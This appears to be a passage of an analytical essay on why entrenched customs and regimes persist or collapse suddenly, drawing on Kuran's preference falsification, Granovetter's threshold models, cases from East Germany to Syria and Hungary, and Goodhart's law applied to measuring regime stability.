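For most of a thousand years, Chinese mothers broke and wrapped their young daughters' feet to keep them small. The Manchu rulers tried to ban the practice in the 1660s and soon gave up. Yet in Ding County, south-west of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to almost zero in 1919.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained the end of footbinding in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) as the collapse of a convention. Families bound their daughters' feet because other families expected it in a bride. Suppose a good marriage is worth 10 units to a family and sparing a daughter's feet is worth 3. If every other family insists on bound feet, a family that stops alone gives up 10 to gain 3. No family would then stop first, even if all of them would prefer a world without footbinding.

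In this example, a family does better to stop binding once fewer than 30% of possible in-laws insist on bound feet. Reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A society needed only enough members to supply one another's children with husbands and wives, so reformers didn't have to persuade 70% of the country. Each family that joined made it easier for the next to do so. The increasing returns that had protected the custom now favored abandoning it, much as they would favor a rival keyboard with enough users.

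Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). From interviews with elderly rural women, they concluded that footbinding kept girls sitting at home to spin and weave, and that it declined when factory cloth made this work worthless. The two accounts are compatible. Cheap cloth may explain why the custom weakened when it did, and Mackie's convention explains why it could then disappear so fast. The convention also explains why the earlier ban failed, since an order from the court gave parents no reason to think that other families would accept an unbound bride.

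### A shift that surveys recorded

Footbinding ended before opinion polls existed, but polls have tracked changing views on same-sex marriage in the United States. According to Gallup, support for its legal recognition rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, and was 68% in 2025.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill wonders whether moral progress resembles Max Planck's picture of science, in which better views win because the people who hold the old ones die. That cannot be the main reason American support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% in 2009 to 60% in 2015, as measured by Gallup. About 25 million Americans turned 18 in those six years, and about 15 million died. Even if every new adult had supported same-sex marriage and everyone who died had opposed it, support would have reached only about 49%. At least half of the rise must have had other causes, almost certainly mainly people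 changing their minds. Dawn Baunach (2012), using a different survey covering 1988 to 2010, also attributed most of the change to individuals revising their views.

The shift has partly reversed among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. A value that spreads this fast may not be stable yet, and polls record only what people are willing to tell an interviewer.

### What a lasting value depends on

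The record supports the claim that values can last for centuries, but mostly where people kept teaching them and penalized those who departed from them. Chinese examiners did both by rewarding families who taught the approved texts and excluding those who did not. Ordinary families enforced footbinding, so the custom needed no official support and a change of law could not end it. In both cases, change came within a generation, once the reward for teaching the texts disappeared or enough families expected one another to stop binding feet.

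The age of a value is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. Footbinding had survived several changes of dynasty by 1889, and a forecaster who went by its age would have expected it to last for centuries more. The forecaster would have learned more by asking who taught the custom, what a family lost by abandoning it, and how many families would have to abandon it together to avoid that loss.

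## Regimes that looked fixed and were not

In a dictatorship, neither the ruler nor the subjects can see who wants the regime gone. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) used this to explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders.

In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. Lenin made a similar mistake early in 1917, when he told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution, which began within weeks.

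### Hidden opposition

Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, in which people under social or political pressure publicly express support they do not privately hold. In his model, each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition after weighing two things. One is how other people will reward or punish the choice, which favours the side with more supporters. The other is the discomfort of pretending, which grows with the distance between a person's public and private positions. People do not consider how their choice affects who governs, because nobody expects their own choice to decide it.

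Each person changes sides once the opposition seems large enough, and those who hate the government most change first. If nobody goes first, a government can have unanimous public support even if most people want it gone. Growing hatred may not change this, because opposing the government alone is still dangerous.

Kuran describes two hypothetical societies in which nobody openly opposes the government. In the first, a revolution could start only if people expected more than 50% to join the opposition, and 80% would eventually join. In the second, this tipping point is 20%, and everyone would eventually join. He measures "revolutionary potential" by subtracting the tipping point from the final share, which gives 0.3 for the first society and 0.8 for the second. Nobody could calculate this for a real country, because it depends on views that people are hiding.

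The model also explains why concessions can endanger a regime. Kuran thinks that milder repression in France before 1789 and in Iran before 1979 made it safer to join the opposition, which revealed how many people were discontented. After a revolution, the new rulers also cannot tell who sincerely supports them. The crowds that shouted for Khomeini included people who had done well under the Shah, and nobody could identify them. Kuran considers this uncertainty a major reason why revolutionary governments purge their own supporters.

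Some of his evidence that Iranians had been hiding their opposition comes from accounts written after the Shah fell. This is a weakness, as he partly acknowledges, because people have good reason after a revolution to claim that they lost faith in the old order earlier than they did.

### One person in a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had already shown that a calm society may differ very little from one on the edge of revolt. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

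If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

The result also holds when thresholds are less neatly arranged. The table applies Granovetter's method to large populations whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25%, so the typical person joins once a quarter of the population has.

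| Standard deviation of thresholds | Share who would act first | Share who act in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 12 points | 1.9% | 4% |
| 13 points | 2.7% | Practically everyone |

Before anyone acts, all three populations look the same and could not be distinguished even by a perfect survey of the average threshold. An observer who knows this can predict that some revolutions will come as a surprise, but can't say where or when. Kuran concluded this in *Now out of Never* (1991), his article on eastern Europe. A regime may be very close to the edge of its basin of attraction without any early warning in public behaviour.

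The example exaggerates how much one person matters. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people act slightly at random, so that someone just short of their threshold might join anyway. At one of the noise levels they used, each of the two people with threshold 2 would have a 45% chance of joining the lone window-breaker in the next round. That makes a 70% chance that at least one joins, and people with higher thresholds might join too. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness made outcomes more predictable, especially in large groups. It could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first. They still agree with Granovetter's main point that what a group does may not reflect what its members want.

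### Eastern Europe in 1989

In June 1953 about 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt, which Soviet troops put down. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) reports that the country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years. From 25 September 1989 people marched in Leipzig on thirteen consecutive Mondays, and more than 300,000 took part on 6 November. The Berlin Wall opened three days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

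Few people had expected anything like it. GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, reproduces survey results on whether Germany's division would end in the foreseeable future. In 1983, 7% of respondents thought it would and 60% thought it would not, compared with 23% and 33% in 1989. At Kuran's request, pollsters also asked East Germans in early 1990 whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. Even the 5% may be too high, since people tend to falsely remember having foreseen events.

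The Leipzig marches look like a cascade. According to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group organised the huge gathering of 9 October, and the authorities did not try to crack down on it. Many who came had feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier, so when the police held back, marching the next Monday became much less frightening.

Karl-Dieter Opp, a sociologist at Leipzig, objected that Lohmann's formal model of the protests lacked data and made unrealistic assumptions. He cited surveys from 1990 which suggest that the protesters had overestimated their chance of success. If so, misplaced confidence may explain some of the participation that Lohmann attributed to accurate news about other people's discontent. But the surveys have the same problem as the Iranian memoirs, because the respondents already knew that they had won.

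The regimes also shared a weakness in their dependence on Soviet force. The Nation's *Empire Falls* recounts that the Kremlin had largely imposed them in the 1940s. Soviet troops kept them in place in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. When Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, signalled that he would not send troops again, he made opposition safer in all of these countries at once. The New York Review of Books lists other favourite explanations, including the Polish pope's visits home and the Hungarian reformers who let East Germans escape across their border. All of these explanations fit Kuran's model as things that lowered thresholds or changed expectations, so we can't use it to tell which mattered most.

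### A system that seemed eternal

According to Berfrois' *The Greatest of Surprises*, taken from an article in *Foreign Policy*, virtually no Western expert or official foresaw the Soviet collapse, and only one Soviet dissident did. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, wrote in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006) that almost nobody around him had imagined the system could end. Yet once it began to fall apart, many people found that they had been ready for it.

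On Yurchak's account, millions of Soviet citizens had no definite view on overthrowing the government until it became a real possibility, rather than a hidden wish to do so. He thinks it too simple to divide Soviet life into public lies and private truths. Members of the Communist youth league raised their hands for resolutions without paying attention to the wording, because taking part left them free to pursue their studies, friendships and music. Many also sincerely cared about equality and education, which they associated with socialism.

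Yurchak's account explains Ukrainian voting in 1991 more easily than Kuran's does. In March, about 70% of voters supported keeping the Soviet Union as a renewed federation. In December, after a failed coup in Moscow, more than 90% voted for independence. The questions were different, and voters in March could support both the federation and Ukrainian sovereignty. But both ballots were secret, so fear of speaking openly can't explain most of the change. Even if people had answered honestly, a poll in 1985 might have missed the danger to the Soviet Union, because many of the preferences that ended it did not exist yet.

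### Syria

Observers first underestimated and then overestimated how long the Syrian government would last. In December 2011, during the uprising against President Bashar al-Assad, Israel's defence minister Ehud Barak predicted that Assad would fall within weeks. Assad lasted another 13 years. Russia's air force intervened in 2015, and with help from Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah the government retook most of the big cities. The front lines hardly moved after March 2020, and many governments concluded that Assad had won. The Arab League readmitted Syria in 2023, the year before Assad fell.

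On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west, and in 12 days they ended the Assad family's 54-year rule of Syria. They took Aleppo within days, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December, when Assad flew to Moscow.

Assad's victory in the civil war had shown that his government could survive with Russia, Iran and Hezbollah fighting for it. By late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had killed much of Hezbollah's leadership. Syrian conscripts earned very little, and Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for the army just four days before he fled. Many conscripts left their posts without a fight. Soldiers have thresholds too, since staying to defend a town is far more dangerous once the neighbouring unit has gone.

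### Hungary

In his August 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill listed Hungary with Russia, China, India, Turkey and Belarus as countries whose leaders had recently entrenched and extended their power. Eight months later, Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán, who had governed since 2010. He conceded on election night. With 98.89% of votes counted, Péter Magyar's Tisza party had 53.21% of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats, while Orbán's alliance had 38.26% and 55 seats (Xinhua, *Hungary's Tisza party wins parliamentary elections, defeating Orban's ruling coalition*, 2026). *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report by the pro-democracy network D-Hub, gives later figures of 141 seats for Tisza and 52 for Orbán's alliance.

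The result counts against Hungary as an example of lasting entrenchment. It is still consistent with MacAskill's narrower point that leaders often secure power for a while and then try to extend it, as Orbán did over 16 years.

One of Orbán's safeguards ended up helping his opponents. Hungary's electoral system gives the largest party a far larger share of seats than of votes. In 2014 it turned about 45% of the vote into two-thirds of the seats for Orbán's party, Fidesz. In 2026 it likewise turned a smaller share of the vote into two-thirds of the seats for Tisza. According to Keystone-SDA's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026), a government with two-thirds of the seats can amend the constitution and replace Orbán's appointees, but with fewer, the Constitutional Court might have blocked its reforms. On D-Hub's figures, nine fewer seats would have left Tisza short of two-thirds.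 Orbán's arrangements might then have survived his defeat, and MacAskill's example would look much stronger.

Heitzer (2026) reports in *Ungarn* that by his hundredth day in office, Magyar was dismantling Orbán's system with Orbán's own tools and had forced out loyalists as senior as the president. The ruling group has changed, but the power that Orbán concentrated has so far passed to his successor. D-Hub asks whether Tisza will reform the rules that now favour it. Orbán may also return, since Fidesz re-elected him as its leader in June (Jutarnji list, *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu*, 2026).

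Hungary shows that an unfair election can still remove a government if enough people vote against it. Hungarians could vote in secret for an opposition party, Tisza, that campaigned openly, and independent polls had shown it ahead for much of the previous year. The Hungarian case is a poor guide to Russia or Belarus, where the government does not let a serious rival win.

### Regimes that outlasted predictions

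North Korea lost its Soviet patron in 1991 and its founder, Kim Il Sung, in 1994. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate that the famine that followed killed between 600,000 and a million people, or 3% to 5% of the population. In 1997, most experts on a panel assembled by the CIA doubted that the country could keep deteriorating for more than five years without collapsing. Nicholas Eberstadt, a leading analyst of North Korea, called his 1999 book *The End of North Korea*.

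Noland argued in *Why North Korea Will Muddle Through* (1997) that North Korea's neighbours feared its collapse and would pay to prevent it. China did send food and fuel, and the United States and South Korea were among the largest donors of food aid.

Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind give a fuller explanation in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010), which separates the danger of revolt from the danger of a coup. To prevent revolt, the government allows no independent organisations, controls information and punishes the relatives of dissidents. To prevent coups, it gives the elite better housing and imported goods, puts relatives and loyalists in key commands, and has several security agencies watch one another. In Granovetter's terms, punishing relatives raises people's thresholds, while controlling information stops them from learning that anyone else has acted. Senior officials also had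 reason to fear what would happen to them if South Korea took over.

All of this fits the facts, but scholars assembled the list after the regime had survived. East Germany also had informers, censorship and privileges for its elite. Kuran cites the economist Gordon Tullock's 1987 observation that very inefficient regimes, such as Albania's and North Korea's, tend to survive indefinitely as long as the ruling elite stays united. Albania's communists lost power in 1992. Tullock may well be right about elite unity, but outsiders often learn that an elite has split only when the regime is already falling.

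Many people also expected Cuba's government to collapse after the Soviet Union did. Andrés Oppenheimer's book *Castro's Final Hour* came out in 1992, but Fidel Castro remained in charge until he fell ill in 2006.

Some of these forecasts may have been wrong because people confuse a high risk with a likely collapse. Suppose a crisis raises a regime's yearly chance of ending from 3% to 12%. The regime still has an 88% chance of surviving the year and a 53% chance of surviving five years at that risk. An analyst who correctly saw the danger and predicted a fall within five years would be wrong slightly more often than right. But this can't fully excuse the forecasts about North Korea. At 12% a year, the North Korean regime would have had only a 2% chance of lasting three decades, so the risk was probably much lower for most of that time.

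### Whether calm makes a regime fragile

In *The Calm Before the Storm* (2015), Taleb and the intelligence analyst Gregory Treverton argued that a country without small upheavals is more likely to suffer a disastrous one. Minor crises reveal weak points and give people practice in handling crises. A government that suppresses them looks stable while the problems accumulate. They compared Syria, which had seemed calm before its civil war, with Lebanon, which had seemed chaotic but held together during the war next door. They gave five signs of fragility: centralised government, an undiversified economy, heavy debt, a lack of political turnover, and no record of surviving past shocks.

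Preference falsification, in which people hide their real views, is one reason a fragile regime can look stable, since a government that punishes every complaint can't tell how many people are unhappy. Holling's distinction between quick recovery and resilience supports the general idea that a system can seem stable and still be fragile, though his evidence came from forests and fish. Assad's fall also fits the prediction that Syria was fragile.

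North Korea fits poorly with the view that centralisation and a lack of political turnover make a regime fragile. Its government is highly centralised and has had no turnover, yet it has outlasted many regimes with more freedom and more turmoil. Lebanon's record of resilience has also become less impressive. Its banks failed in 2019 and its currency then lost more than 95% of its value, though the constitution remained in force.

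The broadest statistical evidence points the other way, at least over short periods. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues studied outbreaks of civil war and other political crises from 1955 to 2003. Looking two years ahead, they found that the risk was highest in partly democratic countries with bitter factional divisions and much lower in full autocracies and full democracies. These results give a dictator little reason to think that allowing some opposition would make the regime more secure.

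Taleb and Treverton could fairly reply that they were describing how bad the eventual crisis would be, as well as how often crises happen. But the claim cannot be tested without a time limit, because someone can always say that a surviving repressive regime is about to collapse.

### What an observer could check

The table lists four regimes at times when their future was in question, with some of the evidence that an observer could have collected.

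| Regime and date | Change of leader already survived | Last serious test of its forces | Main outside support | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, early 1989 | 1971 | 1953, when Soviet troops ended a revolt | Soviet army | Lost power within a year |
| China, late 1989 | 1976 | June 1989, when its own army fired on protesters | None | Party still in power decades later |
| North Korea, 1997 | 1994 | No mass revolt | China and food donors | Kim family still in power decades later |
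| Syria, October 2024 | 2000 | Civil war, with foreign help | Russia, Iran and Hezbollah | Fell in December |

All four had survived a change of leader, so this check does not separate the regimes that lasted from those that fell. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, reports that of 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, 92% left behind a regime that survived. Surviving one such death is therefore only weak evidence that a regime is unusually durable, while a failed succession would be much stronger evidence that it is fragile.

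Having survived a shock is better evidence that a regime will last, provided that the next shock is similar and the regime still has whatever got it through the first. Assad's government survived one rebellion with the help of allies, then fell to a smaller one when those allies could no longer do as much.

How soldiers and police behave when ordered to use force is perhaps the most informative check on a regime's stability. China's army had obeyed such an order in June 1989, but East Germany's forces had not faced a comparable test since 1953, when it was mainly Soviet troops who put down the uprising. Past loyalty may also not carry over to different troops. Kuran recounts that the regiments that normally protected the tsar were at the front in early 1917, and that their replacements were mostly recruits who sympathised more with the crowds. Even Lenin did not expect these troops to disintegrate.

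A regime's durability also depends on whether it could survive without its main foreign backer. If it couldn't, it can last only as long as the backer is willing to help. North Korea survived the loss of a patron, although it found other sources of aid.

Private opinion is the hardest thing to check, but researchers can sometimes measure it with a list experiment. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the groups average 1.5 and 2.2, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

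Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). President Vladimir Putin's approval rating was nearly 90% in direct questions and about 80% in list experiments, so most of his support seemed genuine at the time. The gap was much larger in China, where Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found in 2024 that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only between 50% and 70% did in list experiments. They regard even those figures as upper limits, since some people may not trust the method to hide their answers.

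List experiments are also imprecise. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and typical variation in the answers, the estimate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, compared with two for a direct question put to all 2,000. No independent researcher could run one in North Korea, where the information would be most useful. Observers also need to know more than private opinion, because people with the same opinion of a government may differ in how many others must act against it before they would join.

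## When stability becomes a target

Checks on a regime's stability become less reliable once somebody tries to pass them. A ruler who wants to look secure can clear the streets, arrange a near-unanimous vote, stay in office for decades and forbid changes to the constitution. These can be signs of real stability, but a government can also produce them without being stable. Economists encountered a similar problem in the 1970s, when central banks began targeting numbers they had previously only monitored.

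### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Many central banks in the early 1970s hoped to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Each country targeted the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney that such regularities "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon [them] for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, based on a few observations. He later republished his 1975 paper, on Britain's troubled experience with a new monetary policy, as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Most people now know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target,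 it ceases to be a good measure."

Several things may have gone wrong at once. The oil shock of 1973 disturbed many economic relationships, whether or not anyone was targeting them. Banks that picked the steadiest relationship would sometimes have picked one that had been steady only by luck. People also had a reason to change their behaviour once policy depended on the count.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate these mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. The table gives their four variants, with a regime example for each.

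| Variant | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses a large error | The calmest regime is partly the luckiest |
| Extremal | The usual link fails at extreme values | A 99% vote shows less support than a 60% vote |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing what it measured | A ban on protest empties the streets but leaves the grievance |
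| Adversarial | People with other aims respond to the measure | Officials hide unrest from superiors who would punish them for it |

The last column is a reconstruction. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote about economic regulation, public policy and AI, and there appears to be no established literature applying Goodhart's law to lock-in under that name.

### Picking the calmest regime

Suppose that a regime's apparent stability is its true stability plus an error, such as the luck of having had no bad harvests. True stability and the error both follow bell curves with an average of zero. The regime's expected true stability is then its apparent stability multiplied by the fraction of the total variance that comes from true stability. If the two variances are equal, a regime with an apparent stability of +3 has an expected true stability of +1.5 and an expected error of +1.5.

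The calmest regime is still the best guess at the most stable one, but it is probably less stable than it looks. If true stability and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the highest scorer among 200 regimes has an expected true stability of about 1.9, compared with about 2.7 for the regime that is actually the most stable.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is just the ordinary error of an imperfect measure, whereas the term "Goodhart's law" suggests something going unexpectedly wrong. The objection to the name is fair, but the error matters for claims about lock-in because survivorship bias is an example of it.

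The example also depends on the bell curves, which make very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect in that case. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Something similar happens if one regime in a hundred adds 6 points to its score by fabricating its record.

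| Score | Expected true stability if nobody fabricates | Expected true stability with fabricators | Share of regimes with this score that fabricate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05% |
| +3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1% |
| +4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 17% |
| +5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 80% |
| +6 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 99% |

The fabricators hardly affect the estimate at +3, but nearly all the regimes at +6 are fabricators. An observer who knew this would expect a regime that scored +2 to be more stable than one that scored +6.

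### Votes of 99 per cent

In a competitive election, a government that wins 60% of the vote is usually safer than one that wins 51%. This pattern can't be assumed to hold at 99%, because results like that usually come from a different process, in which voters have no real alternative or officials invent the count. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for.

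In May 1989 East Germany announced that 98.85% of voters had supported the official list in local elections. The Berlin Wall opened six months later. Official results had been around 99% for decades, so they did not show how secure the regime was, even in the years when it was safe.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply outside the usual range. For regimes, a sign of stability changes meaning at extreme values, but the regime itself need not be fragile. Goldstone and colleagues found that full autocracies had a fairly low short-term risk of crisis. A 99% vote under heavy repression is therefore weak evidence of either stability or fragility.

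### The dictator's dilemma

Discontent normally leads to protest, so an absence of protest is some evidence that people are content. But a ban can stop protests while the discontent remains. Manheim and Garrabrant give the similar case of a teacher who changes students' grades, which teaches the students nothing and makes the grades useless as a measure of learning.

The ruler then loses information too, because the more his subjects fear him, the more carefully they hide what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). In a later summary, Wintrobe (2001) describes it as the insecurity every dictator feels about how much support he really has.

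*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania. In August 1968 tens of thousands of people in Bucharest cheered him when he condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In December 1989 party officials assembled another crowd in the same square, and it jeered him. Video of the speech shows his shock, and he was dead within four days.

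Wintrobe argued that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. Gehlbach and colleagues reply that this does not follow, because the police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt. In their model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. A popular ruler always receives a public show of support, but an unpopular one may too, and repression makes this more likely. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which is easier in a more repressive regime and always keeps him in power. If he doesn't, the opposition can challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular.

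Suppose the ruler has a 40% chance of being popular and holding power is worth 1 unit. A challenge costs the opposition 0.3 units, so the opposition will challenge an unprotected ruler if it thinks he is more than 30% likely to be unpopular. The table shows what happens after a public display of support, using made-up costs of mobilising.

| Chance that an unpopular ruler would be cheered | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising | Result |
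|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 0.9 | He does not mobilise, and nobody challenges him |
| 40% | 63% | 0.6 | He does not mobilise, and the opposition challenges him |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1 | He mobilises and survives |

In the last row, the cheering raises the estimated probability that the ruler is popular only from 40% to 43%, so it barely works as a measure of his popularity any more. But he survives because his forces are ready and using them is little burden. The ruler in the middle row is the one who may fall by surprise. He has a 63% chance of surviving, and accepts the risk because mobilising would be too great a burden.

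This is a good answer to Wintrobe's claim that more repression always makes a dictator less secure, but it assumes that the security forces obey and win. In Romania, the army changed sides the day after Ceaușescu's speech.

Gehlbach and colleagues also show how a partly free election can help a ruler survive. The ruler in the middle row could arrange an election that he would always win if he were popular and, through fraud, would win 71% of the time if he were not. A victory would then be just convincing enough to deter the opposition, and his chance of survival would rise from 63% to 89%. The election helps him only because he might lose it. If he were certain to win, the opposition would learn nothing from the result and would challenge him as before.

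### What subordinates report

A ruler also relies on subordinates for information, and they know which figures he rewards. According to the psychologist Donald Campbell's version of Goodhart's law, the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

The political scientist Jeremy Wallace looked for this in China, where growth figures affect the promotion of provincial leaders, and officials under those leaders help to produce the figures. Good Authority's *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable* recounts a leaked American cable in which Li Keqiang smiled at the "man-made" GDP figures of Liaoning, the province he then ran. The cable said he distrusted them and preferred to look at electricity use, rail cargo and bank lending.

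Wallace reasoned that officials had less incentive to falsify electricity figures, which attract little attention. For each province and year, he subtracted growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth. He then compared this gap in years when a province's governor or party secretary changed with the gap in years when neither did. The data covered 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, and he allowed for differences in industrial growth, income per person and the size of the service sector.

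In years when the leader changed, GDP growth exceeded electricity growth by about one percentage point more than in other years. Quarterly data from 2001 to 2008, which used electricity production, gave a difference of 1 to slightly over 1.5 points. Wallace notes that an extra 1.5 points could turn a province with a middling growth rate of 10% into a top performer.

Falsified figures are a more likely explanation than leaders encouraging real activity that uses little electricity, such as services, because the result held when Wallace allowed for growth in construction and the size of the service sector. But Good Authority's *China inflates its GDP statistics* points out that distortion when leaders change need not mean China's growth figures are biased over the long run. *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems* (Jiang and Wallace 2017) finds that informal channels of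 information can substitute for formal ones, so the central government may be less misled than the published numbers suggest.

*Measurement Muddle*, from the American research centre CSIS, reports that China's official national growth rates are not radically higher than most unofficial estimates but fluctuate much less. Larger fluctuations are an early-warning signal of collapse, so officials who smooth the figures could hide the warning even if the reported average is about right.

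Bans on protest make false reports harder to detect. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, considers officials' manipulation of information especially severe in China because the state relies heavily on GDP to judge local leaders and learns little from other sources, such as media exposure and protests. A government that silences complaints therefore has to rely more on reports from the officials people would have complained about.

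Wallace's study is indirect evidence because it concerns economic growth, not stability. Complaints to the central government are a closer example. Chinese local officials could be penalised if too many residents travelled to Beijing to complain. Human Rights Watch reported in *An Alleyway in Hell* (2009) that men working for local governments seized petitioners in the capital and held them in secret "black jails". The detentions reduced the number of complaints that reached the centre and gave the petitioners a new grievance.

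### Real stability in the service of a poor measure

A regime that is truly stable can also fail its founders. It may last as long as they hoped but pursue a fixed proxy for what they valued.

| | False stability | Real stability, poor measure |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The regime will probably end sooner than it seems | The regime will last but pursues the wrong thing |
| What would reveal it | Independent evidence of support and of the army's loyalty | Comparing the results with the founders' reasons |
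| Effect of making the regime sturdier | Reduces the problem | Prolongs the problem |

China's civil service examinations may be an example. The court wanted able and upright officials, but from the late fifteenth century candidates had to answer in a rigid form called the eight-legged essay, and ambitious families studied model answers. The seventeenth-century scholar Gu Yanwu wrote that these essays did as much harm as the ancient burning of the books. Yet the essay remained compulsory until shortly before the examinations ended.

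Benjamin Elman's *A Cultural History of Civil Examinations in Late Imperial China* (2000) gives a more favourable account. He argues that the examinations also gave the elite a shared culture and tied it to the dynasty. If emperors wanted that most of all, the examinations served them well for centuries. A measure can be poor only in relation to some aim, and the evidence about what founders really wanted is often thin. (If their aims were cruel, everyone else may be better off with a stand-in that serves those aims badly.)

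A made-up example shows why the gap between measure and aim can widen. Founders who care about welfare instruct their successors to pursue economic output. At first each unit of output adds 1 unit of welfare, but producing x units also reduces welfare by x²/20 through exhaustion and pollution. As people grow richer, they need extra goods less, so the benefit of each unit falls to 0.6 after 200 years and to zero after 500. The table shows the net effect on welfare.

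| Output pursued | At the founding | After 200 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| 20 | 0 | −8 | −20 |

At an output of 2, output and welfare are nearly equal, so founders who had seen only low output would have little reason to distrust the measure. Stronger optimisation raises output to levels where the harms grow faster than the benefits. The problem worsens over time because circumstances change while the instruction stays the same. After 500 years, a regime that barely tries to follow the instruction loses 0.2 units, while one that follows it vigorously loses 20.

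The successors cannot correct the target. If they could, they would reduce output from 10 to 6 after 200 years, which would give 1.8 units of welfare, and stop pursuing output altogether after 500 years. In an ordinary society, critics may notice that a policy has stopped working and get it changed. A regime that can withstand every disturbance can keep pursuing the wrong target even after people discover the mistake.

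Founders also couldn't avoid the problem just by writing down their values more carefully. *Embedded Agency* notes that giving an artificial agent the right goal is difficult partly because people don't know what they want. Founders drafting a constitution have the same difficulty, and they also have to draft for circumstances they cannot foresee.

### Who corrects the measure

A defender of lasting institutions can reply that the rules may include ways to interpret and amend them. American charity law, for example, has a doctrine that lets courts redirect a charitable gift to a purpose close to the donor's original one. Bryan Mullanphy, a former mayor of St Louis who died in 1851, left part of his fortune to help poor travellers passing through the city to settle in the West. By the twentieth century hardly anyone fitted that description, so in 1934 Missouri's Supreme Court applied the doctrine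 and allowed the fund to help other travellers in need. The fund survived and probably served Mullanphy's aim better than if the court had kept to his words.

So a stable institution does not have to keep its founders' first measure forever. It may instead preserve the procedure for revising that measure, as in a regime that can be changed only by vote or argument.

But someone has to run that procedure, and a faction can capture it. The Honduran judges who declared an unamendable term limit inapplicable were also interpreting a constitution. Founders might require any change to be faithful to their purposes, but whoever judged faithfulness would need a test, and factions would learn to pass it, which is the adversarial variant again. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers some forms of such distortion unavoidable, given the nature of metrics.

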